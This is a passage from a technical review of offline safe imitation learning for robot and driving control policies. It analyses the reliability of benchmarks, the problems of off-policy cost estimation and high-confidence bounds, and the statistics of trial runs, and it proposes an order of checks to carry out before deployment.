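Whether a method keeps to the limit can also depend on which limit the testers chose. When a point robot moves between goals, SafeDICE's average cost is about 39 in the original tests, 36 in the UNIQ tests and 39 in the tests by Seo and colleagues. Despite these similar costs, SafeDICE fails under the UNIQ tests' limit of 25 and passes under the limit of 40 that Seo and colleagues chose.

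### Are the reference policies safe?

A cost close to the reference policy's is reassuring only if the reference policy is itself safe, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

In SafeDICE's original tests, COptiDICE had a higher average cost on Button than plain cloning (111 compared with 98) and broke the limit in 58 per cent of episodes. In the SafeMIL experiments, every imitation method, including plain cloning, had a lower average cost than COptiDICE on the corresponding task.

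We can even work out a minimum for COptiDICE's cost there. SafeDICE's average was 11 below the reference, while its worst fifth of episodes averaged 95 above it. Costs can't be negative, so the worst fifth alone contributes at least a fifth of its own average to the overall average. Writing x for the reference's cost gives

x − 11.07 ≥ 0.2 (x + 95.13)

so x is at least 37.6. The preferred demonstrations for that task have an average cost of 12.5. A policy could therefore match the reference exactly and still be three times as costly as the behaviour it was supposed to recover.

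The return scale has a similar problem. On Point-Goal1, plain cloning scored 1.70. COptiDICE, the reference with a score of 1, therefore improved on a random policy by only about 60 per cent as much as plain cloning did. A score of 1 is easy to beat on this task, although Burnwal and colleagues describe the reference as the best achievable combination of high reward and low cost.

CDT is not a reliable reference either. In the 38-task comparison, its cost was 1.23 times the limit on Point-Goal1 and 2.77 times the limit on Point-Button1, two tasks that are also in the OSIL experiments. CDT may have behaved differently in the OSIL experiments because it learned from a different selection of trajectories. Publishing the reference policies' actual costs and a numerical limit would show whether those policies kept to the limit.

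### Which comparisons are unequal?

COptiDICE, CDT, TraC and FISOR receive the true costs, which offline safe imitation methods don't have. It is therefore impressive when SafeDICE beats one of them, as it beat COptiDICE on Goal and Button, and any loss may be due to the missing cost information.

Seo and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the true labels with estimates from discriminators. The number of tasks within the limit fell from 35 to 4 for FISOR-IL and from 30 to 29 for TraC, and stayed at 20 for CDT. FISOR-IL's excellent result in the first comparison is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in an imitation setting. Seo and colleagues write that FISOR-IL had true costs in that comparison, although their table of inputs marks its costs as estimated.

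The stable totals for TraC and CDT are also misleading. With estimated labels, both methods kept to the limit on all nine driving tasks, but their average return was only 0.23 and their average cost was 4 per cent of the limit. This suggests that they kept to the limit by barely driving rather than by driving safely.

DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks with a single fixed value of its threshold κ. In the detailed comparison with SafeDICE and the cost-labelled methods, Seo and colleagues instead chose κ separately for each task after seeing the test results, so the 31 is the fairer number to use. DexDICE also received safe and fast demonstrations that SafeDICE did not.

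The comparisons among SafeDICE, SafeMIL, OSIL and the simpler baselines are more equal, because all the methods in each experiment received the same two datasets. But the researchers built those datasets using the hidden rewards and costs. They removed low-return trajectories from the archives for SafeMIL and OSIL, and picked clearly unsafe trajectories as the labelled examples. A designer with a real archive has no recorded rewards or costs, and would need people to sort the recordings by hand or accept a messier dataset than any of these tests used.

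## How can a policy be checked before anyone tries it out?

The results in the previous section all come from running finished policies in simulators, where a crash harms nobody. Jang and colleagues ran each policy for 500 episodes, and the Burnwal and Seo teams each ran theirs for 50. A designer who chose offline imitation because trial runs are dangerous can't score a policy by running it on the real system, and if they had a simulator that measured cost accurately, they could have trained the policy in it.

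A cruder simulator still helps. Before their robot trials, Seo and colleagues ran each method for 250 episodes in a two-dimensional simulator. Such a test can expose a policy that drives into walls, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to model.

### Choosing the settings

Researchers also use trial runs earlier, to choose a method's settings. The table lists the main settings and what a designer could do without trial runs.

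| Method | Setting | Value in the experiments | Possible check without trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWBC | η, the share to subtract | 0.5, or the best of eight values after testing | Estimate the unsafe share from a labelled random sample |
| SafeMIL | Bag size and piece length | 128, and 5 or 10 steps | Test how the learned cost ranks held-out trajectories |
| SafeMIL | Temperature of the trajectory weights | 0.5 | Check that a handful of trajectories don't get all the weight |
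| OSIL | Temperature of the contrastive loss | 0.1 | The same ranking test |
| OSIL | Penalty λ₀ | 0.01 or 0.005 | None without an estimate of the policy's true cost |
| SafeDICE | Gradient penalty, learning rate, training length | 0.1, 0.0003, 1 to 1.2 million steps | Compare α̂ with a labelled random sample |
| DexDICE | κ, the share of safe steps to reject | 0.01, or 0.2 on the real robot | Count the rejected steps in held-out safe demonstrations |

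The setting that scores highest on these checks may not be the best one. Suppose that 40 per cent of the archive is unsafe and the labelled trajectories are typical of the unsafe ones. A perfect learned cost would then rank a held-out labelled trajectory above a random archive trajectory in 80 per cent of comparisons, because it would do so every time the archive trajectory is safe and half the time it is unsafe. A cost model that scores 95 per cent has probably learned something unrelated to safety, such as rain on the days the labelled trajectories were recorded.

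Checking κ on held-out safe demonstrations measures how much safe behaviour the threshold rejects, but not how much unsafe behaviour it accepts. On one of the driving tasks in Seo and colleagues' tests, DexDICE's average cost was 1.76 times the limit at the default κ and 0.85 times at the best κ. The return was 0.47 both times, so only measuring cost could have shown the difference.

A classifier that is better at recognising safe steps can produce a worse policy. Seo and colleagues compared five ways of estimating the safe support. On a task where a drone flies along a course, the estimator that best separated safe from unsafe steps scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but its policies had 2.26 times the permitted cost. DexDICE's own estimator scored 0.83, and its policies had 1.07 times the permitted cost at the default κ and 0.68 times at the best κ.

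Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have the same problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on how long buses should wait at stops, notes that researchers commonly choose settings by simulating the "real environment". It instead trains a policy with each setting and compares the average values from the policies' critics, which estimate long-run return. A designer could compare estimated costs in the same way, but the lowest estimate may just be the most optimistic one. Each critic also helped to train the policy it evaluates, so it would be fairer to evaluate all the candidates with one separate critic trained on other data.

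Another option is to learn a model of the environment from the recordings and test settings in it. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) does this with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the result of an action from the most similar recorded steps. It uses the model only to compare settings for an agent that will later learn online. If a car leaves the road, the most similar recorded steps may all come from cars that stayed on it, so the model could predict a safe outcome.

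### Does SafeDICE avoid the search?

Jang and colleagues call SafeDICE hyperparameter-free, which is fair for the unsafe share α because it needs no search. They also used the same learning rate, network size and gradient penalty for all five original tasks, which suggests that some settings carry over between tasks.

The claim doesn't hold for the whole algorithm, because α̂ still depends on the gradient penalty. Somebody also has to decide when to stop training, and an offline designer can't plot the cost as training proceeds, the way researchers can in a simulator.

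Labelling a small sample would catch some failures, such as an α̂ far below the unsafe share that reviewers find. If the two numbers were close, that would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the cloned policy is safe.

### Estimating cost from old recordings

Off-policy evaluation uses recordings of other policies to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual way to select a policy offline, and warns that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment.

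Importance sampling is the most direct method. It gives each recorded trajectory a weight according to how much more likely the new policy is to produce it:

estimated cost = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Cᵢ,  where W = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / πU(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Cᵢ is the total cost of trajectory i, and Π denotes the product of the ratios for all its steps. The estimate is right on average if the new policy only does things that appear in the archive, but it can vary enormously.

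Suppose that 1 per cent of recorded drivers take a dangerous short cut with a cost of 100, and everybody else has a cost of zero. The new policy takes the short cut half the time, so its true average cost is 50, twice a limit of 25. Each recorded short cut has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. With 100 recorded trips, the possible estimates are:

| Short cuts among 100 trips | Probability | Estimated cost |
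|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 50 |
| 2 | 18% | 100 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 150 or more |

More than a third of the time, this dangerous policy appears to have no cost. The standard error is about 50, and reducing it to 5 would take about 10,000 trips.

Long episodes make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. Suppose the recorded drivers choose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses them 55 and 45 per cent of the time. Each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9. After 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so an archive of 2,000 trajectories is less useful than one trajectory from the new policy. The learner also has to estimate πU, and errors in that estimate multiply too.

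Methods based on stationary distributions avoid the long product by estimating one ratio, dπ/dU, for each state-action pair. Jang and colleagues note that the DICE family began with off-policy evaluation. SafeDICE's weights aren't enough to evaluate its cloned policy, because they describe its ideal policy.

Fitted evaluation instead trains a cost critic like OSIL's, but with true costs and a fixed policy, and then averages Q over the starting states. Its estimates vary less than those from importance sampling, but its errors can all have the same sign and add up. If the critic's target is too low by 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the estimate is too low by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

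Both methods are least reliable for the events that matter most. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, an archive of 2,000 trajectories has about a 14 per cent chance of containing none. Actions that nobody recorded are even harder to evaluate. If a policy always leaves the road and no recorded trajectory does, importance sampling gives every trajectory a weight of zero, so the estimated cost is zero. Fitted evaluation can estimate the cost only by extrapolating from other actions. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses the further problem of choosing between estimators.

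All of these methods need cost labels, which the archive doesn't have. Importance sampling needs the total cost of each trajectory, or at least whether it broke the limit. Fitted evaluation needs the cost of each step. Testing a policy with the cost that SafeMIL or OSIL learned would be circular, because a policy trained to avoid the wrong thing would pass a test based on the same mistake. People therefore have to label some trajectories that were not used in training.

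### Tests that can refuse to return a policy

High-confidence methods allow for the possibility that the data is inadequate. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) gave this idea a general form in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user states a limit on some undesirable behaviour and an acceptable probability of error, δ. The algorithm then works in three steps:

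1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising candidate.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the undesirable behaviour, and return the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

One simple upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true cost ≤ estimated cost + M √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

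where M is the largest possible value of W × C. In the short-cut example, M is 50 × 100 = 5,000. With 100 trips and δ = 0.05, the margin is 612. A dataset without any short cuts still gives an estimate of zero, but the upper bound is now 612, so the dangerous policy fails the test.

A safe policy with equally large weights would fail the test too. If its estimated cost were 15, the margin could be at most 10 for it to meet the limit of 25, and reducing the margin that far would take about 375,000 labelled trips. The test is more practical for policies that stay close to recorded behaviour. If 40 per cent of the archive is unsafe, a policy that exactly reproduced the preferred drivers' trajectories would have no weight above 1/0.6 = 1.67. In that case, 2,000 labelled trips would reduce the margin to about 5 if costs were at most 100. Real policies for long episodes rarely match the recordings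 that closely.

The designer must also count every candidate tested. If 20 unsafe policies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee but widens the margin.

SafeDICE, SafeMIL, OSIL and DexDICE have no such test, so they return a policy no matter how poor the data is. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they use diagnostics to monitor the conditions of their safety theorem but don't certify that the conditions hold. A designer could add a held-out test to any of these methods, but it would require extra labels.

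### What a run without violations proves

At some point, somebody has to try the policy. If its true violation ratio is p, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation ratio |
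|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

DexDICE's ten real-robot trials without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation in one run out of four. That bound also assumes independent trials, but all ten runs went past the same two obstacles, so they partly repeat one test. Trials of different policies can't be pooled to bound one policy's violation rate, either. The 250 simulated episodes before the robot test came from five training runs, so each policy had only 50.

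A policy can break the cost limit in most episodes and still have an average cost below it. If 78 per cent of episodes cost 25.5 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 19.9, which is below a limit of 25. A short test can also underestimate the average. Suppose a policy costs 20 in 99 per cent of episodes and 1,020 in the rest. Its true average is 30, but a test of 50 episodes has a 61 per cent chance of including no high-cost episodes and showing an average of 20.

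DexDICE keeps its average cost within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. A stricter test requires a 95 per cent upper bound on that average to be within the limit. Based on the standard errors that Seo and colleagues report, DexDICE fails this test on at least 7 of the 31 tasks. On Point-Button1, for example, its average cost is 0.95 of the limit, but the upper bound is 1.14. These averages also cover five separately trained policies, whereas a designer would deploy only one.

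### When conditions change

Bounds from trials apply only to the conditions of those trials. Suppose a car completes 500 dry-weather trials without a violation, which bounds its violation ratio in dry weather at 0.6 per cent. If 30 per cent of its trips after release are on snow, where nobody has tested it, it could commit a violation on every snowy trip. The bound on its overall violation ratio is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 100, or about 30 per cent. The designer can test the car on snow or keep it off the road when it snows.

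Changing the policy has a similar effect. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained offline under different settings and uses a fixed number of real interactions to look for the policy and amount of further training that give the highest return. This is a sensible way to use a small number of interactions when failures do little harm, but the objective contains no cost limit. Each round of further training also produces a new policy, so clean trials of the old one don't give a bound for the new one.

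### An order of checks

The cheapest checks that can't hurt anybody should come first:

1. Have people label a random sample of the archive, perhaps 200 trajectories, by whether each one breaks the real limit. Keep half of the sample out of every training and selection decision.
2. Use the other half to estimate the unsafe share and compare settings. Reject any policy that gives the recorded actions in unsafe trajectories as much probability as those in safe ones.
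3. Estimate the cost of the remaining candidates by both importance sampling and fitted evaluation, with reviewers marking the unsafe steps. If the estimates disagree, or if a few trajectories carry most of the weight, treat the cost as unknown.
4. Choose one candidate and test its upper bound on the held-out half. With 100 trajectories, this test will often refuse a good policy. The designer can then label more data or treat the policy as unproven in the trials that follow.
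5. Run the policy in whatever simulator is available, including situations that are rare in the archive.
6. Start real trials where a violation does little damage, such as at low speed on a closed course with a person ready to take over. Count every takeover as a violation.
7. Widen the conditions in stages, and keep recording costs after release.

The designer should fix the stop rule before the first real trial. One strict rule runs trials in stages of 10, 50 and 500 and ends testing at the first violation. Suppose a policy has the same chance of breaking the limit in every trial. If that chance is 10 per cent, the policy has a 35 per cent chance of passing the first stage but only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing the first two. If it is 1 per cent, the policy has a 0.4 per cent chance of passing all three. Even at 0.1 per cent, the policy has a 43 per cent chance of failing, so the rule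 also rejects many good policies.

After a violation, the count of clean trials should restart only if the policy or its operating conditions have changed, and the record should include the failed attempts. Otherwise, an unsafe policy can pass by chance if it is tested repeatedly. A policy with a violation ratio of 5 per cent has only an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 clean trials, but over ten attempts at 50 trials each, the chance of at least one clean run is 55 per cent.
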